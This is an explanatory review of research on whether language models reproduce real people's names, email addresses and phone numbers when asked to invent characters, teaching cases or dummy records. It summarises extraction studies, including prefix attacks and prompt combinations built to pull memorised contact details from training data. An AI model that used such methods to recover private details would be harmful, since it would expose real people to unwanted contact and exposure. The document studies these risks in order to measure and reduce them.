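Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that gave only a person's name, or the name and one other contact detail. These produced 172 correct email addresses from mGPT3-13B, a rate of 0.06 per cent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and nearly all of their user names were spelled out in the person's name. The 12 correct phone numbers were all Russian, and the digits of each also appeared in the email address.

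Another test is closer to a request for dummy contacts, because its prompts asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. From 20,000 samples per language for each type of detail, mGPT3-13B produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a rate of just under 0.3 per cent for each. Luo and colleagues call this negligible and note that the output often included generic addresses, such as those beginning "info". It would help to know how many random phone numbers would have matched the dataset by chance, because without that figure we can't tell how many of the 2,074 were memorised.

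Finally, they ran eight membership inference tests, which use a model's confidence to judge whether a text was in its training data. Scores clustered between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### How far the cue argument goes

Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks better than memorisation does, and that earlier work has substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their rates are far lower than those of Subramani and colleagues, whose largest model reproduced nearly a fifth of the email addresses they tested. The two studies used different models, languages and training data, so their figures don't directly contradict each other.

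Another experiment narrows down the reasons for the gap. Luo and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-J-6B, an English-language model that is close in size to Pythia-6.9b and was also trained on the Pile. They used the Enron emails, the correspondence of a collapsed energy company that US regulators made public. The model reproduced only 0.95 per cent of the addresses. The choice of addresses might explain the difference, since model size and the choice of the Pile can't account for it. Subramani and colleagues sampled from all the occurrences they detected across the Pile, so an address that appeared 1,000 times was far more likely to be selected than one that appeared once. Models also memorise repeated addresses best.

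Guessing from names can't explain all the matches that Subramani and colleagues found, because the model reproduced 14 per cent of the IP addresses, and a name doesn't help to predict an IP address. Other cues might explain the matches, since the earlier lines of a server log may contain the same IP address.

The cue test also has a logical problem, because a cue that makes an address easy to guess can also bring back a real memory. If a web page reads "Nora Quill, Example Ltd" and then gives her address, the words before the address have a high cue score whether or not the model memorised the page. Many people's addresses contain their names, so counting only low-cue cases leaves out much of what a model might have memorised. Success with a low cue is good evidence of memory, but success with a high cue could come from memory or guessing, and only a comparison with unseen addresses can show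 how often the model would have guessed right. Luo and colleagues made that comparison for their multilingual models, and the argument is convincing for those models. It is a much weaker basis for conclusions about current chat models, which are many times larger.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) provide evidence from larger models in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They also used the Enron emails but excluded every address that followed one of six common patterns, such as first name, dot, surname. They then asked chat models for 200 of the remaining addresses, giving each owner's name and allowing up to ten attempts per address. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, gave 15.5 per cent of them correctly. Qwen3-8B, which is closer in size to the models that Luo and colleagues tested, gave 0.5 per cent correctly.

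The researchers then trained the models further on 1,052 factual questions, none of which contained an email address. DeepSeek's rate rose to 37.0 per cent. When asked to list Enron addresses without being given any names, it produced 50 real ones before the extra training and 83 after. About 82 per cent of its answers were real both times. Random guesses would hardly be right four times out of five, so the model must have memorised many of these addresses.

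The 15.5 per cent may still include some guesses, because the six patterns do not cover nicknames or a surname followed by a first name. As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for the addresses of 100 fictional employees. The models never produced one, but those addresses contained arbitrary two-digit numbers, which probably made them harder to guess than the real ones. The Enron emails have been public for many years and researchers use them often, so a model may have seen these addresses far more often than those of an ordinary private person.

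The two studies suggest that small models mostly guess, while at least one very large model has memorised some hard-to-guess addresses. Neither study tested requests for fiction. For an invented character, the most useful evidence of memorisation is a detail that neither the prompt nor the rest of the character makes likely. An employer's name in the user name or domain of the character's email address is almost no evidence, but an arbitrary staff number that belongs to a real person with the character's name is hard to explain without memorisation.

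### Why a coincidence can still do harm

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that common personal details are not unique enough for a meaningful privacy violation, because the person can plausibly deny any connection. That is reasonable for a name alone when 340 people share it, but less reassuring once the story also names a city. In the earlier example, there was a 29 per cent chance that at least one person in the city had the character's name. If anyone there does, the chance that exactly one person does is about 84 per cent, so a local reader would usually have only one candidate. If a corrupt notary in a story has the same name and town as a real notary, the real one has the same problem whether the model memorised a page about them or never saw their name.

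If a fictional character's phone number happens to match an assigned one, a stranger can get unwanted calls, whatever the character's name is. The FCC counts a number as assigned only if a customer is using it.

The cause matters for prevention. Deleting every page about the notary from the training data would prevent memorisation, but the model could still combine the same first name, surname and town by chance. Tiwari and colleagues similarly expect efforts to remove specific text from a dataset or a trained model to largely fail when the model produces that text because its words are common.

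## How does the wording of a request steer an invention toward a real person?

People who ask for a fictional case usually add details to make it fit a lesson, a plot or a form. Each detail changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, and some make it much more likely that the model will reuse a real event or person from its training data. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, reviewed more than 250 studies, mostly of base models, and warned that slight changes in wording can lead to plagiarised text, among other faults.

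### How details narrow the possibilities

Suppose a nursing lecturer asks a model for "a medical error case". Imagine a million answers to that request, 100 of which retell one documented event, an anaesthesia error at a hospital in a small town. The lecturer then asks for an anaesthesia case, names the town and finally gives the year. Suppose also that one in ten of the other answers is about anaesthesia, that one in 500 of those takes place in the town, and that one in 20 of those takes place in the right year. (All these numbers are invented.) If we keep only the answers that fit each new detail, this is what remains:

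| Request | Answers about the real event | Other answers | Share about the real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical error case | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| In anaesthesia | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| In the named town | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| In the given year | 100 | 10 | 91% |

This is conditional probability:

P(event | details) = P(event and details) / P(details)

The real event makes up 100 in a million of the possible answers, and it fits every detail in the request. Only 110 in a million answers fit all those details, so including the details raises the real event's share from 100 in a million to 100 in 110, or about 91%. The town rules out most of the other answers, because very few of them take place there.

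The table probably overstates the effect, because a chat model doesn't generate a million answers and discard the ones that don't fit. When the lecturer names a town, the model can take a stock story about a mislabelled syringe and set it there. If it always did that, the real event would stay at 0.01 per cent however specific the request became. But pretraining teaches a model which towns, years and events occur together in real text, which pushes the result towards the figures in the table. A chat model asked to invent a case presumably falls between the two.

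The effect also depends on the model having retained a real event that fits. If it hasn't, more details only make the invention more specific. The lecturer can't tell which has happened. They may also have chosen the town and year because of a half-remembered news story, and those details would then fit the real event better than random ones would. Changing the year might not help much, since the model could describe the same event with the wrong date.

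### The model's own choices become context

The detail that steers an invention toward a real person can come from the model as well as the user. Each word the model writes becomes part of the context, so an early choice, such as a surname, changes which employer, accident and outcome it is likely to write next.

Suppose the model has learned about a nurse from newspaper coverage of the event. When the story needs a surname, the model gives the nurse's real one a 2 per cent chance. If it picks that surname, the nurse's real hospital has a 60 per cent chance of coming next, and after both, the real outcome of the disciplinary hearing has an 80 per cent chance. The probability of all three is:

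0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0096, or about 1 per cent

If the surname did not affect the later details, and the hospital and outcome had chances of 5 and 10 per cent, the probability of all three would be only 0.01 per cent. The links between the details make the full match almost 100 times as likely. In 98 of 100 answers, the model picks another surname and probably produces a case that doesn't resemble the nurse's. But a lecturer who asks for 50 separate cases has about a 38 per cent chance of getting at least one with all three real details.

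Tests by Ferrando and colleagues and by Anthropic found that models have internal signals for familiar names, but the tests used factual questions rather than fiction. They don't show whether a surname the model chooses partway through a story triggers the same signals, or whether those signals make a real person's history more likely to follow.

### First names that bring in famous people

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) measured this kind of pull in early base language models. They gave the models short openings ending in a famous person's first name and checked whether the most probable continuation was that person's surname. One opening was the name alone, and the others resembled a news report, a notice of a new biography and an introduction to a best friend.

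The results for people who often appeared in US news show how much the opening mattered. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, was trained on web pages, while its predecessor GPT was trained mainly on fiction.

| Opening | GPT-2 XL | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| News report | 62.0% | 7.0% |
| Biography | 45.1% | 12.7% |
| Best friend | 21.1% | 1.4% |

The same first name could also lead to different people. GPT-2 XL gave "Rubio" a probability of 98.1 per cent after "Marco" in the news opening. In the biography opening, the most likely continuation was "Polo", at 68.4 per cent. In the best-friend opening, no continuation had a probability above 2.3 per cent.

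The difference between GPT and GPT-2 probably comes from their training data, because the smallest GPT-2 is about the same size as GPT but produced the news figures' surnames in 38 per cent of cases on average, against 5.3 per cent for GPT. Size did matter when the models were given only the name. The smallest GPT-2 then produced the famous surname in 22.5 per cent of cases, less than half the rate of GPT-2 XL, but the two did about equally well with the news opening.

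The influence went beyond surnames. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 short descriptions of a person for each first name, removed the name, and trained classifiers to identify the missing name. The average score for GPT-2 XL was 0.549 out of a perfect 1, but "Bernie" scored 0.966 and "Donald" 0.922. A character called Bernie could therefore pick up traits of a real senator even without a surname.

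These results involve famous people and old base models, and none of the openings asked for a story. Without more details, a first name shared by thousands of private people is unlikely to lead a model to any one of them. Still, the best-friend result suggests that a request for a mock news report is riskier than a request for a story about a friend.

### Stock names

Current chat models often do the opposite and reuse a few names of their own. The 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected also repeated jobs and places. About half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 49.1 per cent combined a name, a profession and a location from a list of 61 words. Hamilton and Mimno used very short prompts but mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex ones.

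The stock names are much more common in generated stories than among real people. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared generated names with official registers and found that "Leo" accounted for 16.6 per cent of characters in French stories but 0.7 per cent of births. None of the most frequent names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular in the US register.

This habit shifts the risk from most people to a few. Suppose a model invents a million characters with full names, and one stock name accounts for 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 characters. Suppose five people in a country of 340 million have that name. If the model had picked names in proportion to the population, the expected number of characters with the name would have been:

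1,000,000 × 5 / 340,000,000 = 0.015

The name shared by the five people therefore appears more than a million times as often as it otherwise would. If stock names account for 90 per cent of all characters, everyone else's name appears about a tenth as often. Readers may eventually recognise a stock name as a sign of generated text, as they do with "John Doe", but someone who searches for one of the five could still find many invented crimes and illnesses.

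In the ordinary stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated, most characters had no surname, and only 3 to 5 per cent of names had more than one part. Their method for making names more varied raised that share to between 39 and 43 per cent. Greater variety may therefore increase the number of chance matches with real people, because a full name identifies someone far better than a first name does.

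When the researchers told models not to use their 20 most frequent names, the share of first names that appeared in the official register fell from 52.2 to 20.2 per cent in English and from 42.7 to 8.7 per cent in German. They treat this as a loss of naturalness, but it helps privacy because a name like Zorvath, which Llama 3.3 used 78 times under the ban, is unlikely to belong to a real person. Before the ban, Llama had mostly used roles such as "the detective", which are safer still, and had named characters in only 12 per cent of its stories.

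### Text that resembles the source

A request can also bring out a real person's details by resembling the page on which they appeared. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, separated this effect from the effect of a name. They use "memorisation" narrowly, for cases where a model produces a detail when given the text that preceded it in the training data. They use "association" for cases where the model produces the detail from a prompt written without access to the training data, usually one containing the owner's name.

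They tested GPT-Neo, a family of base models that had seen the Enron emails in training, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because these followed an obvious pattern. The largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, gave these results:

| Prompt | Correct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of original text | 285 | 8.80% |
| 50 tokens of original text | 177 | 5.47% |
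| Name in the style of an email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| Name in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |

The header prompt is the most revealing. A shorter piece of the same header, with the same name, produced no correct addresses. The extra words contained no information about the person, so their resemblance to the training text must have made the difference. When Huang and colleagues tried the header prompt on addresses that were not in the training data, accuracy fell from 1.24 to 0.19 per cent, so guessing explains only part of the original result. Still, 36 of the 40 addresses followed common patterns, such as first name, dot, surname, as did 243 of the 285 addresses that the model produced from 200 tokens. Luo and colleagues' study of cues shows why such matches should be interpreted cautiously.

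Names were much more useful for predicting email addresses when the prompt also revealed the domain, the part after the @ sign. With five examples from the same domain, the largest model got 37.06 per cent of addresses right. A simple rule that applied common patterns got 46.85 per cent, so most of the model's correct answers required no memory of anyone. If a model asked for ten sample employees at a real company combines common names with the company's usual address format, some of the addresses may well work.

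Huang and colleagues concluded that the risk to any particular person was low, because attackers seldom have the original text and the models were poor at association. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise treats association as the greater danger, while acknowledging that it may depend on memorisation. This focus makes sense for an attacker looking for a particular person. But a user who wants a dummy contact isn't looking for anyone, so weak association offers little protection. The model only has to reproduce some memorised person's details, and the user may happen to write something that resembles a real page. Huang and colleagues recognise that models could reveal addresses by accident.

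A prompt can help draw out one person's details even if it resembles the text around someone else's. In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J-6B on the phone numbers of 1,952 people in the Enron emails. Prompts that gave only a person's name found at most about 0.15 per cent of the numbers. When the researchers added text that had come before another person's number, the best combination of prompt and added text found 0.92 per cent. Adding a sample of computer code looked unpromising, because it moved the model's internal representation of the prompt further from that of the original text.

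Nakka and colleagues' headline figure of 6.86 per cent is higher, but it counts anyone whose number came up at least once in 2,308 attempts, so luck could have played a considerable part. Colleagues in one office often share all but the last four digits of their phone numbers, which leaves 10,000 possibilities. If a model knew the shared digits and made 2,308 different guesses at the rest, it would find the number about 23 per cent of the time without having memorised it. A single guess would succeed only 0.01 per cent of the time, so the 0.92 per cent figure is better evidence of memorisation, even though the researchers picked the best of 128 added texts after seeing the results.

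In an ordinary request, a developer might paste in three rows from a real staff directory and ask for 20 more in the same style. If the model has memorised the directory, those rows could lead it to reproduce the next real entries. Asking for an obituary or an email with a full signature also calls for the kind of text in which private details appear.

Zhang and Mireshghallah's 2026 test of DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that names alone may reveal more in newer models. But in controlled experiments that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, surrounding text helped more than a name did.

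### Details from the user's own conversations

A model can also copy a real person's details from its context, which in many assistants now includes notes about the user from earlier conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design that places these notes as plain text in the instructions for each new conversation. The model can therefore receive a note that the user had a panic attack at school alongside a request for a story about a nervous teenager.

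One tested failure, "Parallel World", occurs when a user asks for a story or scenario about someone else and the model gives that character the user's own address, medical history or relatives' names. In one example, a user wanted help designing a punk rock musician for a comic book. The stored notes described the user as a senior brand strategist who collected vintage typewriters, had banned band T-shirts at work and worried about having sold out. Models gave the musician the same corporate career, typewriters and worry, so the user's colleagues might well recognise the user in the character.

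Across 18 models, the average failure rate on these requests was 45.1 per cent. That is not an everyday rate, because there were only 19 such requests and the researchers had used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and requests that provoked failures. They also ran each request three times and counted it as a failure if any of the three answers failed. If every answer had the same independent chance p of failing, then:

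1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.451, so p ≈ 0.18

Some requests were surely more likely to fail than others, so the true rate for a single answer is between 18 and 45 per cent. The scoring may also miss some privacy problems, because another model rated how much the notes had damaged the answer and could have passed a good story that included the user's street.

The wording of the request mattered here too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 200 requests in which notes from one part of a user's life could intrude on another, including the 19 about characters. When they randomly swapped the notes between requests, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate. Requests that repeated a distinctive phrase or name from the notes had a failure rate of 52.5 per cent. Sometimes a single word was enough, as when a request for deep-sea documentaries led models to bring up the user's fear of deep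 water.

Failure rates also varied widely between models. Across all 200 requests, GPT-5.2 failed 4 per cent of the time and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed 91 per cent of the time. Some of the notes were about people other than the user, such as a brother who kept borrowing rent money, so a story could expose someone who had never used the assistant.

Users may not know what an assistant has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for invented people with unusual personal details and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. On average, the memories visible to users contained about 20 per cent less than the assistants had stored. All five still revealed some details after the researchers deleted everything. Copilot stored 25 per cent more, and Claude 15 per cent more, when the conversations included pasted text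 with words such as "remember", which can easily appear in a forwarded email.

None of the six questions in that audit concerns fiction, so the audit shows what a story could draw on, but not how often stories draw on it. In the nearest experiment, Gemini wrote emails to other people on the user's behalf and revealed 31.9 per cent of the stored details that Jarin and colleagues tested.

Other tests of memory also use practical tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 details each, only some of which were appropriate for a given task. The violation rate for individual details reached as high as 69 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the same profiles for tasks such as writing to a landlord, reports that further training on harmless data can make models worse at leaving out inappropriate details. A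 story gives a model even less guidance than a letter to a landlord, because almost any detail could suit a character.

A private detail can influence a text without appearing in it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that could infer some health conditions and financial events in a user's stored notes from routine answers that didn't state them.

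Uploaded files create the same problem more obviously. Suppose a manager uploads a real appraisal and asks for a fictional one in the same style for a training course. The model should copy the layout and tone but not the employee's illness or missed targets, though the wording of the request leaves unclear what counts as style. If the model changes only the name, everyone in the department may still recognize the employee.

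The manager at least has the original and can compare the two documents, which a user can't do when the details come from training data. Someone whose assistant reuses a note from months ago may not be able to compare them either, especially if the note never appeared in the list of memories.

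## How often do ordinary requests bring out training text?

Chat models regularly repeat short stretches of web text when people ask for everyday things such as letters, tutorials and stories. They seldom copy long passages. Researchers have measured both fairly well, but nobody knows how often an invented text contains a real person's details. The amount of copied text doesn't reliably show this, because a story can copy several sentences without mentioning anyone real, or expose someone by giving only a name and a town.

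### Copied text in everyday answers

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chat models 3,696 prompts covering 15 writing tasks, from satire and fictional letters to film reviews and encyclopedia articles. None of the prompts were designed to extract training data. The models were 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini, which have since been replaced by newer ones.

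The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead. They looked for runs of at least 50 characters that appeared there exactly, making allowance for anything the model had copied from the prompt. The overlap rate is:

overlap rate = characters in matching runs of 50 or more ÷ all characters in the answer

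An answer of 2,000 characters that contains two such runs, of 60 and 90 characters, has an overlap rate of 7.5 per cent. Average rates ranged from about 7 per cent for Gemini to just over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in 72,839 logged conversations between real users and older models, so their own prompts were not unusual in this respect. The true rates may be higher, because the models could have learned from later or private text that the search did not cover.

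Fifty characters is only about eight words, and many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across". Others were more distinctive. GPT-4o wrote a phrase about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages. The overlap rate counts both kinds equally, so on its own it can't show how much the models had memorised.

Aerni and colleagues compared the models' output with stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. In all three groups, the median human text had no 50-character match, while the models' medians went as high as 7.5 per cent. The human average was also lower for stories and explanations, but for film reviews it was over 7 per cent because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 human reviews with at least 80 per cent overlap, 101 were copies of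 older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites.

When the models wrote news articles about real events covered by their training data, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. Stock newspaper phrases should be about as common in both, so memorisation probably explains much of the difference. However, there were only 20 prompts of each kind.

### Fiction overlaps least

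Expository writing, such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles, had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 per cent overlap. Half the stories the models wrote from prompts on a Reddit writing forum had no 50-character match.

Overlap also varied among creative tasks. Half the fictional travel blog posts had more than 5 per cent overlap, perhaps because a post about a real country resembles thousands of existing web pages. Recommendation letters and statements of purpose, which Aerni and colleagues class as argumentative writing, had more overlap than any of the creative tasks. A sample recommendation letter also needs an invented student and referee, and usually a university. But such letters are full of conventional phrases, which may account for most of the overlap.

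Nearly every answer contained a 30-character match, about 2.5 per cent contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. The longest match was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article about black holes. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 barely changed the overlap rate. Asking for original text lowered the average rate but did not prevent all long matches.

These results don't tell us how often personal details appear, because a name, a phone number and a town can fit into fewer than 50 characters. A story that gave a character a real nurse's name and number in otherwise new sentences could have an overlap rate of zero. The passage about black holes has a high overlap rate but doesn't reveal anyone's personal details.

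The models also credited some copied quotations to the wrong person. When asked for a news article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a sentence from the company's announcement and presented it as a quotation from Elon Musk. Aerni and colleagues found this recombination by checking quotations by hand.

Newer models may copy less training text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google's Gemma 3 models memorised significantly less than its earlier models. That result comes from a prefix attack, which gives the model the opening of a training passage to continue, so it may not hold for ordinary requests.

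### Everyday sentences and prefix attacks

Barmina and colleagues compared prefix attacks with prompts that contained no training text, using three base models with public training data. Comma has 7 billion weights and learned from English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and learned from about 6 trillion tokens.

The researchers searched each model's full training data for exact matches, rather than a sample of the web. They also removed any everyday sentence that appeared in the training data, since it would have worked like a prefix attack. The table shows how often an output contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. Each figure comes from about 10,000 outputs.

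| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder (English data) | DFM Decoder (Danish data) | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| New sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Everyday sentences brought out far less training text than prefix attacks. But in three of the four columns, the models produced more long matches with no prompt than under attack. The exception was DFM Decoder on English data, because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt. Prompting with a single common word produced fewer long matches than an attack, but on a broader measure that includes near-exact copying, the two did not differ significantly in three of the four comparisons.

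Barmina and colleagues summarise such comparisons with a propensity score:

propensity = rate without an attack ÷ (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

A propensity score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally in response to everyday sentences and under attack. For everyday English sentences, DFM Decoder's near-exact copying measure was 0.0061, compared with 0.026 under attack, so its propensity was 0.0061 / (0.0061 + 0.026), or 0.19. In Danish, the two values were 0.0008 and 0.046, which gives 0.017. The score would stay the same if both rates were ten times as high, so readers also need the rates themselves to tell how often users receive copied text.

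Most of the long matches from unprompted outputs were licences, code and templates, which rarely matter for privacy. Some of the rest probably contained names. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers, including probate summonses, and OLMo 3 sometimes produced thesis cover pages, which normally include a real student's name. The researchers did not count names.

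Some of the copied text was rare in the training data. In 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs, the longest match began with 50 tokens that occurred only once in that data, compared with 5.1 per cent under attack. Tests that check only for an expected answer would miss most of the copying, because under attack only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of outputs continued the original document correctly for 50 tokens, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

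These results may not apply to chat models. When someone types "Write a story", the model also receives formatting and usually instructions from the developer, so the prompt is not empty. Barmina and colleagues warn that chat training could raise or lower the rates. They also did not test prompts that mention a document's subject without quoting it, such as the nursing lecturer's request for an anaesthesia error in a named town.

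### Contact details in sample code

Programmers often ask for sample code, which may need a dummy customer or a contact address. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, tested whether such details can come from training data. They distinguish unintentional disclosure, where a user receives sensitive information without looking for it, from malicious disclosure, where an attacker who knows part of the training data tries to get the rest.

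The researchers tested two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. To measure unintentional disclosure, they gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics problems. They checked the answers for any email address, US phone number or secret key (a code that gives a program access to a service) that also appeared in the code part of the training data. To measure malicious disclosure, they took code from the training data, hid a sensitive detail and asked the models to supply it. They counted a disclosure only if the model gave the correct detail.

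On a single attempt, up to 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts and up to 0.63 per cent of malicious ones produced a match. With ten attempts per prompt, the rate for ordinary prompts was 0.54 per cent for the older version and 0.1 per cent for the newer one. The newer version's rate for malicious prompts was 2.41 per cent. Ordinary prompts produced email addresses and phone numbers but no secret keys.

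These percentages rest on very few cases. The published counts for ordinary prompts total 16 for email addresses and 14 for phone numbers across both versions. Still, the newer version disclosed less by accident but 29 per cent more under attack, so a developer who tests only attacks could draw the wrong conclusion about ordinary use.

Some of the 30 cases may not involve anyone's contact details. The search treated any 11-digit number starting with 1 as a phone number, and code for a mathematics problem can contain such a number for other reasons. The search could also have accepted placeholder email addresses that many programmers use. Either would pass the check if it appeared anywhere in about 90 million code files.

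Rabin and colleagues tested problems on unit conversions, geometric shapes and general programming, which rarely call for contact details. A request for 20 dummy customers calls for email addresses and phone numbers, so the model has many more chances to reproduce a real one. The rate for such requests, which they did not test, could be much higher than 0.05 per cent.

### Rare events in large numbers of answers

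Even a very low rate produces many cases when millions of people use a model. If each answer independently has probability p of containing a real person's details, the probability of at least one such answer among n is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing training text, the chance that at least one of 1,000 answers does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. That chance reaches 50 per cent at 693 answers and 95 per cent at 2,995. The average is one such answer per 1,000, but about 37 per cent of batches that size contain none and some contain several. At Rabin and colleagues' rate of 0.05 per cent, a service that answered a million coding requests a day would produce about 500 matches daily, though the rate comes from a small, old model.

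The same formula helps measure extraction. Most tests try each training passage once with greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculated how many attempts are needed to reach a chosen probability of producing a passage at least once. In one example, greedy decoding missed a passage that ordinary sampling produced 16.2 per cent of the time, or about once in six attempts. The researchers generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

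Hayes and colleagues apply the formula to one prompt at a time. The formula can give the wrong answer if p is an average over many prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 brings out a real person's details in 10 per cent of answers, while the other 99 never do. The average rate is 0.001. If 1,000 users each send a different, randomly chosen prompt, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them receives real details. If one user instead picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times, the chance is only about 1 per cent, but if that prompt is a risky one, about 100 of the answers will contain real details.

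The results from Barmina and colleagues and from Rabin and colleagues show how much this matters. The third column applies the formula to the average rate for a single attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Ten attempts (formula) | Ten attempts (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long match, everyday sentence, Comma | 0.9% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Long match, prefix attack, Comma | 13.6% | 77% | 35.9% |
| Contact detail, ordinary code, OLMo-7B | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.54% |
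| Sensitive detail, malicious prompt, newer OLMo-7B | 0.63% | 6.1% | 2.41% |

The formula gives more than double the measured rate for attacks, because some prompts succeed repeatedly while most never do. It comes close to the measured rate for ordinary prompts, which suggests that many prompts each produce a little of the accidental copying, although the coding figures involve very few cases. If so, developers could not prevent most of it by blocking a small set of risky requests.

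The formula also works poorly for a single long answer, such as a list of 1,000 dummy customers, because each row influences the next.

### Studies that come close to counting people

No published study appears to have measured how often real people turn up in answers to requests for fiction, personas or dummy records. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes fairly close. It reports a manual check for personal details in 75 texts from each of nine models, where each text was the longest of five attempts. Personal details appeared in 15.4 per cent of all the texts, 31.1 per cent of those from Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and none of those from ChatGPT.

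The definition was broad and included websites, email addresses and the names of living people whom a text wrongly credited with some work. The rate was 25.2 per cent for prompts that began like the title of a scientific paper. In response to these, models often credited real researchers with claims they had not made, so the count included recombination. But the prompts were titles, blog topics, factual questions and the openings of well-known texts, and no category consisted of requests to invent a person.

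ChatGPT's zero also doesn't rule out a true rate of a few per cent. Some prompts produced refusals, and the published percentages are consistent with 66 usable answers. If the true rate were 4.4 per cent, there would be a one in 20 chance of finding nothing in 66 answers.

*Privasis* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of synthetic private records, includes a more direct check. Its researchers took 100 generated profiles and had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for real people who matched the name, age, sex, citizenship and contact details. For 15 profiles, Gemini found several possible matches. The name was identical for eight of these profiles and similar for seven, but other details differed and no email address matched. Gemini labelled three more profiles as exact matches, but the researchers rejected these matches after finding major differences in age and contact information. GPT-5,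 which also had web search, classified none of another 1,000 profiles as real.

Finding no complete copies of real people in 1,000 profiles is good evidence that such copies are rare in that dataset. If GPT-5 could recognise every real person, a rate above 0.3 per cent would be unlikely. But a web search can easily miss a private person who appears on one or two pages. If GPT-5 could recognise only half of the real people, the limit would rise to 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 profiles in a million.

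The check also set a demanding standard for a match, so it could not detect profiles that combined real details with false ones. A profile with the wrong age may still have drawn on a real person's name and nationality. The three rejected matches may well have been coincidences, but the differences in age and contact details don't prove that they were. The check also doesn't show where each name came from, which would matter for applying the result to names that a chat model invents.

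Synthetic profiles made without real data as input are not necessarily private, because the language models that write them learned from text about real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) calls its method "fully privacy-preserving" because it needs no real data. The method uses language models to write more than 7,800 comments by imaginary people on a simulated social network. Supporting the privacy claim would also require checking the models' output.

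### What a direct count would need

A direct count would best start with real requests for characters, teaching cases and dummy records, taken from chat logs with the users' consent. Requests that researchers write might contain too few or too many of the towns, dates and occupations that can point to a real event. The researchers would also need a chat model with fully public training data, including the dialogues used for chat training, so they could check whether a page about a person was in the data.

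A search for memorised text would have to find documents that contain several of a character's details, such as the surname, employer and town, even when they are paragraphs apart. Looking only for long runs of copied text could miss these matches. The search should also cover the prompt and any stored notes about the user, so that a name copied from an uploaded file does not count as memorised.

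Each apparent match would then need checking, because models invent many plausible contact details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) used deliberate extraction prompts on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older base model. In an average run of 5,000 prompts, the model produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were among the Enron addresses in its training data. For phone numbers, the figures were 939 and 15. Counting every plausible string would have given about 60 times as many cases as the researchers could confirm, though they checked only Enron details and may have missed real ones from elsewhere in the training data.

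A confirmed match can still be a coincidence, so the study would need to estimate how many matches to expect by chance. It could do this by randomly swapping surnames between characters of similar age and background in the same region, then repeating the search. Swapping breaks any link the model had learned between a surname and the other details, without changing how common each surname is.

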